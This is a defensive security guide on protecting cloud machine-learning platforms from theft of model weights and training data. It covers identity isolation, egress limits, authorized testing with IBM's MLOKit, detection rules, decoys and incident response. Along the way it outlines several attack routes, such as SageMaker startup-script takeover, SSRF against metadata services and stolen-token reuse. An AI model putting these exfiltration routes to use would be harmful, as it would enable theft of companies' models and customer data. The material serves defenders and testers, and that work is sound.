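Google lets a company control what each training job can read by choosing the service account the job runs under. An administrator creates the account, grants it access to the necessary data and lets the scientist name it when submitting the job. In Google Cloud's example, many people launch jobs in one project, but each person's jobs can access only one BigQuery table or one bucket.

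The company also has to attach its own account when it deploys a model to an endpoint, because narrowing a service agent's permissions has no effect on the container that serves the model.

Several details affect how far this approach can go:

- Google Cloud allows 20 of these accounts per project, region and service. That is plenty for one account per team but may be too few for one per dataset.
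- Google always uses a default account to download container images, so a custom account cannot restrict access to the images.
- If the custom account belongs to a different project, the customer has to let Google's service agent issue tokens for it. If the account will also serve predictions, the service agent needs permission to administer it. The service agent then belongs in the inventory as another way to obtain that account's access.

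The biggest gap is that a job submitted without a custom account still runs under the default service agent, which is why the hospital group moved its four teams into separate projects. It can use custom accounts for finer divisions inside each project but should not rely on them to keep teams apart.

On Azure ML, people who share a workspace can usually reach each other's files and credentials, so each project needs its own workspace, storage account and compute identities. On SageMaker, each project needs its own execution role instead of a broad role that everyone shares.

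Separate identities add little protection if a scientist can use any of them. Cloud providers therefore control who may use an identity as well as what it may do. For example, Google Cloud lets a person use a service account to copy a model between projects only if they have permission to act as that account. The bank should grant such permissions separately for each identity, because a thief who can choose among identities will take the one with the most access.

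Some permissions let people run code even though their names don't suggest it. Hawkins demonstrated this on SageMaker with leaked AWS keys that had full SageMaker access. The attacker stopped another user's notebook machine, attached a startup script and restarted the machine, which gave the attacker full control of it. Few researchers need to change startup scripts, so a company can reserve that permission for administrators. On Vertex AI, it should also let only administrators update an agent or view a Ray cluster, because XM Cyber used those permissions to take over service agents.

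The bank also needs to restrict its three contractors, whose write access to the workspace's storage account lets them run code as other people. It can give them a separate storage account for uploads and have a job check the files before copying them across. Contractors can then upload data without being able to edit a notebook. The check delays their data only briefly, so this is one of the least disruptive fixes available to the bank.

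Microsoft now runs scheduled jobs from a copy of their code, but later edits can still affect new jobs. Orca Security recommends making important scripts immutable, so that nobody can overwrite them, and comparing each script with a known fingerprint before running it. It also suggests keeping old versions, which helps undo a change but does not prevent the altered script from running. Immutability suits scripts that rarely change but would not work for notebooks, which scientists edit all day.

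Using separate identities for each project slows work down. A researcher who joins a second project has to request access, and a joint study needs someone to decide which data to share. If approvals take weeks, teams will be tempted to ask for one broad role again, so the company should assign someone to answer requests quickly.

### Limiting the tokens a machine gives out

Cloud providers have made it harder for attackers to get credentials from the metadata service through SSRF. The newer version of AWS's service requires a program to obtain a session token with a different type of request before requesting credentials. Google and Microsoft require a special header. An attacker who controls only the URL a server requests can't change the request type or add the header.

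The older version of AWS's instance metadata service answers a simple request, and CraftedSignal advises companies to isolate MLflow servers from it. Requiring the newer version usually doesn't disrupt researchers' work, although very old software may fail until someone updates it.

If the MLflow server uses a workload identity to reach the artifact store, it gets its tokens from the metadata service. Blocking that service completely would therefore stop the server from reading models, and the obvious repair would be to give it a static key again. Letting only the MLflow program through the firewall to the service would not help either, because the webhook request comes from that program. The bank should instead require the newer version or the header, and give the server's identity access to only one artifact bucket.

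None of this stops an attacker who can run code on the machine, because they can send the right requests in the right order, as any legitimate program does.

On Azure ML's compute instances, the bank can at least control whose token the code receives. Orca Security recommends turning off single sign-on and giving each instance its own identity with the minimum permissions. Code hidden in a shared notebook would then get the instance's limited access instead of the full access held by the head of data science. Scientists would have to sign in manually whenever a notebook needs their own permissions. Signing in puts their token on the machine, so they should do it only when the instance's identity is not enough.

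### Separating viewing a model from downloading it

Many people need to know that a model exists, how accurate it is and which version is live, but far fewer need its weights. Vertex AI has a separate permission for exporting models, but Google's ready-made roles often include more permissions than a person needs, so Google Cloud recommends custom roles. Its example is a role that can only request predictions, granted on one endpoint, which is all the access the bank's payment system needs.

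Vertex AI's administrator role includes permissions to set access rules on individual endpoints and agents, but not on individual models. A company that wants two teams to view only their own models will probably have to put each team's models in a separate project.

On any platform, removing the download permission works only if the company also blocks access to the bucket behind the registry. On SageMaker, the company can remove an auditor's read access to S3 while leaving their read-only access to the platform, which would have stopped IBM's theft. The separation is weaker on Azure ML, because anyone who can retrieve the workspace's storage key can use it to read the model files.

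MLflow has permission levels for reading, using, updating, deleting and managing, but none for downloading. A company should therefore assume that anyone who can read a model can copy it, and should test this on its own server. To limit the damage, an administrator can confine a role to a single workspace, according to MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*. The company can also stop the server from passing on files and require separate permission for the storage bucket, but then every scientist who needs the files must hold a storage credential.

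For valuable weights, a company can require a second person to approve each download. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's approval. The access expires automatically. A thief with one stolen login would have to deceive the approver as well. Researchers have to wait for approval, especially if an evaluation fails at night. The rule also does not cover the endpoint, whose workload identity must be able to load the weights without approval.

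Hawkins adds a simpler measure, deleting old model files. A thief can't copy a file the bank has already deleted, though a researcher may occasionally have to retrain a model to reproduce an old result.

### Issuing a token for one dataset

A job's workload identity can usually read everything the job might ever need. A narrower method gives the job a token for only the dataset it is about to read. Databricks, which sells a data and machine learning platform, does this through Unity Catalog, its catalogue of data and permissions. Databricks' *Unity Catalog credential vending for external system access* describes the process for programs that run outside its platform:

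1. An administrator allows external access, which Databricks leaves off by default, and the catalogue's owner grants a person or program the right to request tokens.
2. The program asks for one table and states whether it wants to read or also write.
3. Unity Catalog checks the requester's permissions.
4. It creates a short-lived token that works only for the table's location in cloud storage.
5. The program uses the token to read the files directly.

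Unity Catalog has permanent access to all the data and creates narrower credentials using cloud features such as AWS session tokens or Azure's shared access signatures, according to Databricks. The storage service enforces the limits on those credentials.

The same method works for a storage path or a volume, which is a folder of files that the catalogue controls. A company could put one model's weights in a separate volume and issue tokens for that model alone. Tokens for volumes were still in preview, and outside programs could read but not write to the volumes that Databricks manages.

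Suppose the hospital group used this system for its 2 TB of treatment records. If a job printed its token in a log, a thief who found it before it expired could read those 2 TB but none of the other 38 TB. But the requester's login, which is used to obtain the token, may have much wider access. If it can read all the hospital's tables, a thief who has that login can request a token for each one. Each project therefore needs its own requester with access only to that project's data.

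The hospital would also have to remove any direct access the job's workload identity has to the buckets. Otherwise an attacker could ignore the narrow token and use the broad identity. Unity Catalog becomes an important target, because whoever controls it can reach everything.

Databricks does not issue these tokens for tables with row filters or column masks, which limit what each user can see, probably because a token opens the underlying files, where nothing is hidden. If the hospital masks patients' names, it has to move them to another table before it can use this method.

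Researchers may hardly notice the tokens if their software handles them. Ray, for example, has a function that loads a Unity Catalog table and obtains the token automatically. Users of programs that do not support the system would have to request tokens themselves or keep using broader access.

BigML's alternative keys offer a simpler form of the same protection, but they do not expire, so the customer has to replace them regularly.

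### What a running job can still read

A training job has to read its data and an endpoint has to read its weights, so an attacker who controls either can read them too, however carefully the company has set the permissions. Google Cloud confirms that a training or prediction container can use anything its service account can access. The attacker can also read the code, the environment variables, any model the job has loaded and the results it is producing. Hawkins points out that an attacker at an endpoint can see customers' requests and the model's answers.

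The measures so far would change the five entries in the bank's inventory as follows:

| Credential | Change | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Key to the workspace's storage account | The bank replaces the key and blocks outside networks | Use the key from a machine inside the network |
| Login to the MLflow server | Scientists move it from the notebook to a secret manager | Fetch it with code that runs in the notebook |
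| Password to the customer database | The bank removes it from the training cluster | Nothing, if no job needs the database |
| Token for the cluster's managed identity | The identity keeps access to the payment records only | Read the payment records from a job |
| Token for the head of data science | The bank turns off single sign-on | Steal a token while the head is signed in by hand |

Anyone who can submit a job can still access the payment records. The bank can require a colleague to review training code before it runs on those records, and let scientists experiment freely on made-up or anonymized data. Review slows work that depends on trying many small changes, so it is worth requiring only for the most sensitive data.

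Hawkins also recommends shutting down unused machines automatically and limiting how long notebook code can run, so that an attacker has less time on a machine. A run-time limit can also interrupt a researcher's long calculation, so it has to be long enough for legitimate work.

### Limiting outgoing traffic

Once an attacker can read a file, the remaining defense is to make the file hard to take away. A company can let its training machines connect only to approved destinations, and it can limit how fast data leaves.

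In 2025, Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave its systems, to protect the weights of its Claude models. It called the control preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. Because the weights are large, a slow connection makes them take longer to steal, which gives the security team more time to notice unusual traffic and block the transfer. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits low enough that copying the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised much of its network. Setting the limits also had a side benefit, according to Anthropic, because its staff had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

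Anthropic's weights take up several terabytes. At 10 Mbit/s, a 2 TB model would take more than 18 days to copy. The 140 GB model discussed earlier would take 31 hours, but its adapter would take about two minutes.

A lower limit does not solve the problem, because it slows both transfers in the same proportion. To delay the 168 MB adapter for a full day, the company would have to limit traffic to about 16 kilobits per second, which is slower than a dial-up modem and too slow for researchers to work with. Speed limits therefore suit large language models, while the bank's fraud model and any adapters need strict control over who can read them and where a machine can send them.

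The limit also has to apply to the machines' combined traffic. If 20 machines can each send 10 Mbit/s, a thief who controls them all can split the 140 GB model between them and steal it in just over an hour and a half.

Researchers will notice a list of approved destinations more than a limit on outgoing speed. With the list, they have to ask before installing a package from an unlisted site or sending results to a personal account. The speed limit doesn't slow their downloads of datasets and software.

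It is hard to judge how well Anthropic's controls work because the company has not published results. In 2025, it still planned to reduce exceptions and bypasses. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's latest account lists ten controls, including this one, but the public version omits the caveats on six of them and does not identify which six. Anthropic designed the controls against criminals and corporate spies, and does not claim that they would stop the most capable state attackers or insiders who already work with the weights.

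### Setting rules on the storage itself

Limiting how fast data can leave the training machines doesn't slow a copy made inside the cloud, such as the export that began Hawkins and Thompson's theft from Vertex AI. If the copy goes to the thief's own bucket, the thief can download it at full speed. Companies are also likely to exempt cloud storage from such limits, because training jobs constantly read and write large files there.

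The company therefore needs the cloud provider to enforce a rule on every write to storage. Anthropic uses the cloud's own policies to prevent anyone from writing model weights to storage outside its security perimeter. The bank could likewise allow its users and workload identities to write only to buckets it owns. Combined with the rule that restricts which networks can read from those buckets, this would restrict both the read and the write needed to copy data.

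A rule that limits where data can be sent should also block the attack in which Google's software development kit uploaded a model to someone else's bucket, if the rule covers the machine making the upload. It protects adapters as well as large models because it doesn't depend on file size.

The bank should set these rules above the project level and give no platform identity permission to change them. Otherwise, an attacker with as much control as the service agent in Unit 42's ModeLeak attack, which could create and change buckets, might remove the rules first. On Vertex AI, the bank should also test whether its rules apply to the copies in Google-managed storage, outside its own buckets.

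The rules make sharing slower. If a team wants to publish a model or send data to a university, an administrator has to approve an exception. The administrator should give the exception an end date so that it does not stay open permanently.

### Which measures stop which routes

The table shows the effect of each measure by itself. "Stopped" means the attack would fail in the form that attackers or testers used. "Reduced" means it could still work but would give the attacker less or take longer. The first measure includes restricting which networks can reach the storage. The entries for the last measure assume that the company's rules do not cover Google's managed copies.

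| Route | Private network and login | No saved keys | Separate identities and storage | Limits on machine tokens | Separate download permission | Tokens for one asset | Traffic and storage rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray cluster or Marimo notebook open to the internet | Stopped | Reduced | Reduced | Unaffected | Unaffected | Reduced | Reduced |
| LiteLLM flaw or leaked master key | Stopped | Unaffected | Reduced | Reduced | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
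| MLflow's webhook test | Stopped | Unaffected | Reduced | Stopped | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| MLflow's job feature without a login | Stopped | Reduced | Reduced | Unaffected | Unaffected | Reduced | Reduced |
| Leaked AWS key that can read SageMaker models | Stopped | Stopped | Unaffected | Unaffected | Stopped | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Leaked BigML key | Unaffected | Reduced | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Reduced | Unaffected |
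| Data scientist's stolen login | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Unaffected | Reduced | Unaffected | Reduced |
| Vertex AI job or agent under a default service agent | Reduced | Unaffected | Reduced | Unaffected | Unaffected | Reduced | Reduced |
| Malicious model on a Vertex AI endpoint | Unaffected | Unaffected | Reduced | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Model upload to an attacker's bucket | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Stopped |
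| Edited notebook or script in Azure ML's storage | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Unaffected | Unaffected | Reduced |

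## Testing the defences and detecting theft

None of these measures fully stops a thief who signs in with a data scientist's stolen login, because the thief can still do whatever the scientist is allowed to do. The bank needs to know how much a thief could access with such a login in practice, and whether anyone would notice a theft.

An authorized test can show whether the bank's defences block theft and whether its security team detects the attempt. A tester signs in as an ordinary researcher and tries to list and download models and datasets that the researcher doesn't need. The bank then checks what its security team saw.

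### Setting up the test

The tester should get a new account with exactly the same roles as an ordinary data scientist, because a test with an administrator's account would show only that administrators can read everything. Before the test, the bank should write down which models and datasets the account is meant to open, so that it can tell whether a successful download is a problem.

The bank can plant a harmless file, such as a small model trained on made-up payments, beside each sensitive one, with the same permissions. If the tester can download the planted file, a thief could download the real one, so the tester doesn't have to copy real customers' records. Tests that change a model carry more risk, and Hawkins recommends running them outside production.

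| Attempt with the test login | What success would mean | Record to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Download another team's planted model from the artifact store | The login can copy weights the scientist has no use for | A file read in the storage log |
| Retrieve the key saved in a test datastore | A thief could keep access after the bank disables the login | A request for workspace secrets or storage keys |
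| Submit a job that reads a planted record from outside the project | The job's workload identity has too much access | A file read under the cluster's identity |
| Download another team's planted model through the MLflow server | The server's login does not separate the teams | An artifact download in the server's access log |

The security team should not know the date of the test, but one manager should, so that nobody shuts down the live fraud model because of the test. The tester notes the time of each attempt. Afterwards the bank compares those times with the times of the first log entry, the first alert and the first response.

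A run of refused requests may be the earliest sign that a thief is exploring, because a scientist seldom has a reason to try one forbidden bucket after another. Azure's storage logs list failed requests as well as successful ones, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot with storage resource logs*.

If the tester copies a model and nobody notices, the bank should fix the access permissions before it fixes the alerts, because an alert usually arrives after an attacker has taken the file. The bank should also repeat the test whenever a team starts sharing a bucket or the provider changes a default identity.

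### What MLOKit does

A tester can make most of these attempts by hand, but each platform works differently. IBM's testing tool, MLOKit, automates them. Hawkins and Thompson released it to show companies how attackers could misuse MLOps platforms and to help defenders build detections for this misuse. At the time, they noted a lack of public detection rules for these platforms.

The first version of MLOKit, from January 2025, covered Azure ML, BigML and Vertex AI. Hawkins says version 1.1 added SageMaker and MLflow in June 2025. The tool's public description, *MLOKit*, published under Hawkins's online name, h4wkst3r, lists a version 1.2 that also works with the AI platform of the data company Palantir.

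| Kind of action | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Check whether a credential works | All six |
| List and download models | Azure ML, BigML, Vertex AI, SageMaker, MLflow |
| List and download training datasets | Azure ML, BigML, Vertex AI, Palantir |
| Upload a dataset | Palantir |
| Replace a model's files with altered ones | Azure ML, SageMaker |
| List notebook machines and attach a startup script to one | SageMaker |

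MLOKit logs in with a valid key, token or password supplied by its user, then sends requests through the platform's official API, as a customer's own software would. The result therefore depends on the login's permissions, and installing the latest patches may not change it.

The same design limits what a test with MLOKit can prove. The tool does not exploit SSRF, take over a service agent or edit a colleague's notebook in Azure's shared folder, so testers have to try those routes separately. Otherwise, the bank could get a clean result for every data scientist and still be open to theft through its three contractors.

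By default, MLOKit's requests include the tool's name in the field that identifies the program making them. Hawkins suggests searching MLflow's logs for that name. The search is worth running because it takes almost no effort, but anyone can change the field. If the name triggered the bank's only alert during a test, the bank should count the test as undetected.

### Whether to publish such a tool

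Security researchers have long disagreed about publishing attack tools. Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's adversary simulation work, describes both positions in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. Opponents argue that public tools make attacks easier and cause harm sooner. Fussell partly supports them, noting that state-backed attackers adopted Mimikatz, a program that extracts Windows passwords, almost immediately after its release, and that ransomware operations have used control software written for testers.

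Supporters answer that defenders need the same tools, and that secrecy is poor protection because capable attackers will work out the methods anyway. Hawkins and Thompson believe that attackers are already pursuing private toolkits for MLOps platforms. This is a reasonable guess, but they give no example, so it doesn't show that criminals already knew the methods in MLOKit.

MLOKit mainly saves an attacker time, since anyone with a valid key could write a similar program from the providers' public documentation. It is most useful to a criminal with hundreds of stolen credentials for several platforms, who can quickly find out which ones still work and which models they give access to. It is much less useful to a thief who wants one bank's fraud model. The actions added in 2025 are more dangerous than the original ones, because replacing a model's files or attaching a startup script can let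 an attacker run code.

A tool of this kind lets defenders set off their own alarms, which is otherwise hard to do safely. Hawkins also published detection rules with the 2025 research. The rules for Azure ML cover theft, poisoning and exploration of both models and datasets, and those for SageMaker cover model theft, model poisoning and malicious startup scripts. These benefits make a good case for publishing the tool, at least for the functions that list and download files. But criminals can use it on the day of its release, while a company benefits only after it has run a test and acted on the result.

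Fussell thinks sharing among professionals has usually done more good than harm, but doubts this will last. Turning a published technique into a working attack used to take skill and practice, and the delay gave defenders time. AI models that have learned from published research shorten that delay. Fussell expects the most advanced work to move into private groups, which would make it harder for newcomers to learn and for security vendors to build detections from public research.

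This concern applies more to new techniques than to MLOKit, which uses the platforms' official interfaces. An AI model can learn those interfaces from the providers' documentation, whether or not IBM publishes the tool.

### Records of theft in Azure

Cloud providers usually log administrative actions, such as creating a machine, by default. Reads of individual files are far more numerous, and the customer normally has to turn on logging for them and pay for it. Copying model weights involves reading files, so a company that keeps the default settings may have no record of the theft.

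NetSPI advises companies to watch for requests to list a workspace's secrets or a storage account's keys. Azure automatically records both in its activity log. These requests can give early warning, because a thief will probably need a key before changing a notebook in storage. But a thief who already has the key, for example from an old support ticket, doesn't need to request it and so won't trigger this warning.

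Most of the other records depend on a diagnostic setting, which tells Azure which logs to keep and where to send them. Azure ML generates detailed workspace logs, but the customer has to route them somewhere before anyone can save or search them, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Machine Learning*. The storage account needs its own setting, which has separate categories for reads, writes and deletions. The bank needs the read category to see someone copying a model and the write category to see someone altering one. NetSPI recommends watching for unusual changes to notebook files in the file share.

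Azure ML also has shared registries, which teams use to exchange models between workspaces. Their read log is especially useful for investigating theft because, according to Microsoft, each entry includes the user's identity and the item's name and version. An ordinary storage log may be less helpful. It cannot identify a thief who used the storage account key, since everyone who uses that key presents the same credential.

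For Azure ML, Microsoft recommends alerts for failed deployments, unusable machines and use of more than 90% of the computing quota. These help keep the platform running, but a thief can copy every model without triggering any of them, so the bank should not assume that they cover theft.

Hawkins's rule for detecting a replaced model combines several of these logs to look for reads of model and datastore entries alongside file downloads from storage and uploads to it. The rule matches records by subscription and resource group, so two colleagues doing ordinary work might together trigger an alert. An analyst would have to check whether one account took all the actions.

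### Records of theft in AWS, MLflow and Vertex AI

For SageMaker, Hawkins's theft rule looks for one identity, at one internet address, that does all of the following within 24 hours:

- lists the models
- requests the details of a model
- checks whether a storage bucket keeps old versions of its files
- downloads a file.

CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, does not record the download by default. Reads of stored files are data events, and customers have to turn on logging of these for each type of resource, at extra cost, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. Without that logging, the rule cannot produce an alert. The bank might take the lack of alerts to mean its models are safe, which is another reason to test.

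A company can limit the cost by recording data events only for certain buckets, and AWS's *WKLD.07* recommends recording them for any bucket that holds sensitive or business-critical data. A configuration that records only writes won't log any downloads, and one that names individual buckets won't cover a new bucket until someone adds it.

The rule also misses a thief who doesn't take all four steps within 24 hours. Someone who already knows where the weights are can skip the catalogue and download them, and someone who lists the models on Monday might not return until Thursday. The bank can add a simpler rule that flags any download from the model bucket by an identity other than its endpoints and training jobs, but it will then get more false alarms.

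Hawkins's rule for malicious startup scripts is probably more precise. It triggers only when someone lists the notebook machines, creates a startup configuration, attaches it to a machine, and stops and restarts that machine, all within 24 hours. Data scientists rarely do this. If only administrators have permission to change startup scripts, the bank can check any alert with the administrator concerned.

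An MLflow server's web access log records both searches of the model catalogue and downloads of artifacts. Hawkins advises companies to turn this log on when they start the server and to send it to a central system, where analysts can compare it with other records. The 2025 instructions are for Gunicorn, the web server program MLflow used at the time. MLflow's current documentation shows the server running on Uvicorn instead, so the old settings may not work after an upgrade. The bank should download a planted model from the upgraded server and check whether the download appears in the log, and whether the entry identifies the user or only an address.

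The MLflow log is complete only if all files pass through the server. When scientists download straight from the bucket, the bank has to rely on the storage log. SageMaker can also host MLflow, and AWS treats activity there as another type of data event, so the customer has to turn on logging for it.

On Vertex AI, Hawkins and Thompson advise customers to enable Data Access audit logs and build alerts from them.

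| Sign of possible theft | Where it appears | What the company must turn on |
|---|---|---|
| Request for workspace secrets or storage keys in Azure | Activity log | Nothing |
| Reads of model and datastore entries in Azure ML | Workspace resource logs | Diagnostic setting on the workspace |
| Downloaded weights or edited notebooks in Azure | Storage resource logs | Diagnostic setting on the storage account |
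| SageMaker model files downloaded from S3 | CloudTrail | Data events for the bucket, including reads |
| Artifact download from a company's own MLflow server | Web access log | Access logging on the server |
| Activity on an MLflow server hosted by SageMaker | CloudTrail | Data events for SageMaker MLflow |
| Access to models and data on Vertex AI | Google Cloud audit logs | Data Access audit logs |

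### Why most alerts are false

Every action in these rules is also part of a data scientist's job. A scientist who wants to compare a new fraud model with last year's will list the models, look up the old one and download it. Some people need storage keys for their notebooks, so even a request for a key may be innocent.

Elastic's *Potential Azure OpenAI Model Theft* (2025) describes a public rule for detecting theft from Microsoft's service for OpenAI models. It lists authorized model training and large transfers during scheduled updates among the causes of false alarms.

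Requests to the metadata service are even harder to interpret. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) examines attacks on AI workloads in Azure's service for running containers. In one, a malicious package arrived in a container that served a model, and 86 seconds later identity credentials had left the cluster. The installation looked normal because thousands like it happen every day. The request for credentials also looked normal because legitimate programs send the same request with the same headers.

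Suppose the bank's data scientists trigger the theft rule 20 times a day through legitimate work, and a thief triggers it once a year. That makes 7,300 false alerts a year (20 × 365) for one real one. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert, finding that one theft takes more than 1,200 hours. The analyst would probably stop reading the alerts carefully long before the real one arrived.

The bank can improve the odds by adding a second condition. Suppose the theft comes from a location that the person has not used before, and only 2% of the legitimate matches do. That leaves 146 false alerts, so about 1 alert in 147 is real. The analyst gets an alert every two or three days and spends about 25 hours a year on them. If the thief also takes a model that the person has never opened, and only a tenth of the 146 false alerts involve such a model, about 1 in 16 is real.

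| The rule matches | False alerts a year | Real alerts a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any listing and download of a model | 7,300 | 1 | About 1 in 7,300 |
| The same, from a new location | 146 | 1 | 1 in 147 |
| The same, for a model new to that person | About 15 | 1 | About 1 in 16 |

Each extra condition also gives the thief another way to avoid the alert. A thief who controls a scientist's workstation can work through it and appear to be at the usual location. If half of all thieves do this, the location rule catches only one theft every two years, and about 1 alert in 293 is real. A thief who takes the scientist's own model also avoids the last rule. The bank should therefore keep the full logs even if it sends analysts only the narrow alerts, because someone may need the rest after an incident.

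Once the bank's storage rejects connections from outside its network, a download from a new location should fail, and the bank can treat the failed request as a sign of attempted theft. Thieves who succeed will mostly be inside the network already, so location is less useful for detecting them.

The amount of data read can help detect theft of large models. Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* shows how to total the reads and bytes for each storage container from the logs. A 140 GB copy of a language model may stand out from a team's normal activity, but a copy of the bank's 50 MB fraud model will not.

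In an attack as fast as the one Sharma and Sedai describe, a human analyst would probably respond too late to stop the attacker from taking the credentials. The bank could suspend accounts automatically, but doing so on every alert from the location rule would lock out 146 innocent people a year, so automatic suspension makes sense only for signals that almost never have an innocent cause.

### Decoy credentials and models

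A company can get a signal of unauthorised access by planting decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A decoy credential looks like a real key but opens only an empty storage account. A decoy model has a tempting name in the registry but worthless weights in the artifact store. Anyone who uses either is probably exploring without permission.

The best place for a decoy depends on how a thief would search. A thief who collects every datastore credential, as NetSPI's tool does, would pick up a decoy key along with the real ones. A decoy login in a shared notebook would cover the contractors' route. A decoy model works against a thief who downloads everything in the catalogue, but it may not attract one who already knows which model to take.

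A decoy key triggers an alert when someone tries it, which may be days after the thief copied it. The bank has to log access to the empty account and should allow connections from anywhere, so that a thief who tries the key from home leaves a record. The account must have no route to real data. The bank should also keep its list of decoys where data scientists cannot read it, because a thief with a scientist's login could otherwise read it.

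Decoys still produce some false alarms. A backup job may copy the decoy model, a curious scientist may open it, and the bank's own search for saved passwords will find the decoy key. Suppose there are five false alarms a year after the bank has excluded its routine jobs, and half of all thieves touch a decoy. With one theft a year, the bank gets an average of 0.5 real alerts and 5 false ones a year, so 1 alert in 11 is real. That ratio is better than for any rule in the table, but decoys miss half the thefts, so the bank needs both decoys and rules.

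Some companies already have accounts that could serve a similar purpose. Sharma and Sedai report that 51% of the workload identities Microsoft observed in production were completely inactive. Deleting an unused identity is safer than watching it, but until an administrator has confirmed that nothing depends on it, the bank can set an alert for any use, which should have few innocent explanations.

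The decoy servers that watchTowr and Wiz ran recorded attacks from the open internet, but a thief inside a private workspace already has a login and may know what to look for. The bank can gauge the value of its own decoys by not telling the testers about them, then counting how many the testers touch and timing the security team's response. Criminals may search differently from testers, so the count is only a rough guide.

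## Responding when a platform has been compromised

Once the bank knows that an alert is real, it has to stop the attacker and find out what they took. It should work in this order:

1. Isolate the affected machines from the network.
2. Preserve their contents, together with the platform's logs and the cloud provider's.
3. Revoke every credential the attacker could have obtained.
4. Establish what the attacker read or changed.
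5. Rebuild the platform from clean copies.

The bank should isolate compromised machines first, because an attacker who still controls one can request a new token as soon as the bank blocks the old one. If the bank has enough staff, it should preserve evidence and revoke credentials at the same time.

### Why patching is not enough

Patching a platform keeps new attackers out but doesn't revoke credentials that have already been copied. Google Cloud warns that an attacker can move stolen tokens to their own machine and keep using them after losing access to the machine they broke into. Arghire reports that after the MLflow attacks in August, watchTowr told companies to patch, review their logs and check for exposed credentials.

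The attacker may also have left another way in. The criminals whom Gund and Maniath describe secured continued access to the gateways they exploited. An upgrade might not remove a program or account the attacker added. Google Cloud tells customers to look for service account keys, user accounts and SSH keys created during the incident. Building a new server from a clean image is safer than repairing the old one, because the bank can't be sure it has found every change.

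### Acting fast without destroying evidence

The bank should cut a compromised server's network connections and leave it running while someone copies the memory and then the disk. The memory may contain the attacker's programs and the tokens they requested, and it disappears when the machine shuts down. Deleting the server would stop the attacker immediately, but it would destroy the best record of what they did. If nobody can cut the connections within a few minutes, the bank should shut the machine down, even though this loses the contents of its memory.

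On a platform with small models, it is a bad idea to watch an attacker for a while to learn more, as some security teams like to do. The attacker can copy a small model, such as a bank's fraud model, in less than a minute.

NetSPI notes that Microsoft manages the machines behind Azure ML's compute instances, and customers can't handle them like ordinary virtual machines. So the bank may not be able to copy an instance's memory or disk itself, and should find out before an incident what Microsoft can provide.

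Revoking access can destroy evidence too. On Google Cloud, a company can delete a compromised service account, disable it, or apply a deny policy that blocks sensitive actions. Google Cloud notes that a deny policy lets investigators work without destroying the account. Disabling or deleting the account immediately cuts off every job that uses it.

The bank should copy all the logs to an account that none of the platform's identities can change. An attacker who controlled the tracking server could have edited its web access log, so the cloud provider's log is usually more reliable where the two differ.

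### Revoking static keys

When the bank revokes a static key, every program that still uses it stops working. Google Cloud therefore advises customers to create and distribute a new key before revoking the old one. That order suits a key that might have leaked, but if an attacker is already using the key, the bank should revoke it at once and accept the outage.

An Azure storage account has two keys, and an attacker may have both. Microsoft's *Regenerate storage account access keys* tells customers to update both the Azure ML workspace and its datastores after a key change, because updating only one may cause errors. In *Azure Machine Learning resync keys not working*, Jim (2020) describes a fault of this kind, in which every new job failed after a key change with a 403 error, meaning the server refused the request. Such errors are a nuisance, but they help the bank find datastores it forgot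 to update.

A deleted key may also keep working for a while. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon tested this ten times by deleting a key and continuing to send requests with it. The keys worked for between 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, although according to Google's console they could no longer be used. Google service account keys stopped working after about five seconds. Google reopened Leon's report as a top-priority bug in May 2026, so the delay may be shorter now. Leon advises companies to allow 30 minutes for an API key to stop working and to watch for requests that use it in the meantime.

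### Revoking signed links

Azure's shared access signatures and S3's presigned URLs are signed links that let anyone who has them open particular files until the links expire. Someone with a suitable key can create a link on their own computer, so the account's owner may have no record of it.

An attacker who signs a link with an Azure storage account key also chooses its expiry date, unless the bank has enforced a limit. According to Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies*, the bank can end such a link early only by changing the key or, if the link depends on a stored access policy, by deleting that policy. An attacker has no reason to use such a policy, so in practice the bank has to change the key.

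That does not end a user delegation link, which relies on a Microsoft identity instead of the account key, as Microsoft's *Manage storage account access keys* explains. These links last seven days at most, according to Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures*. The bank can end them sooner by revoking the delegation key that signed them or by removing the identity's roles. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* warns that either change may not work immediately because Azure caches both.

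A presigned S3 link stops working when the credential that signed it stops working. But S3 checks a link's expiry only when a download begins, according to AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*. A thief who starts copying a 140 GB model one minute before the link expires can finish, as long as the connection doesn't drop. AWS does not say whether revoking the credential would interrupt the download.

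### Blocking tokens already issued

A company often can't cancel a workload identity's token, so it has to take away the permissions behind it. Each provider handles this differently.

Google Cloud confirms that nobody can revoke a service account's token, so the customer has to block the account until the token expires. If an administrator unblocks the account before then, the stolen token works again.

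On AWS, an administrator can revoke a role's sessions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that this adds a rule denying all actions to credentials issued before the revocation or within roughly 30 seconds after it. Credentials issued later are unaffected, so revocation works only once the attacker can no longer use the compromised machine to get new ones. It doesn't work for service-linked roles, which belong to AWS's own services.

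A company can instead remove the role's permissions, but a bucket's own policy may still grant the role access. In that case, AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* tells customers to add an explicit deny for the bucket.

Azure is the slowest of the three to cut off access if the bank starts by deleting the managed identity. The identity's existing tokens remain valid until they expire, and Azure's permission system may keep accepting them, according to Microsoft's *Managed identities for Azure resources frequently asked questions*. Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* states that deleting an identity doesn't delete its role assignments, which may be why the tokens still work. The bank should remove the role assignments before deleting the identity.

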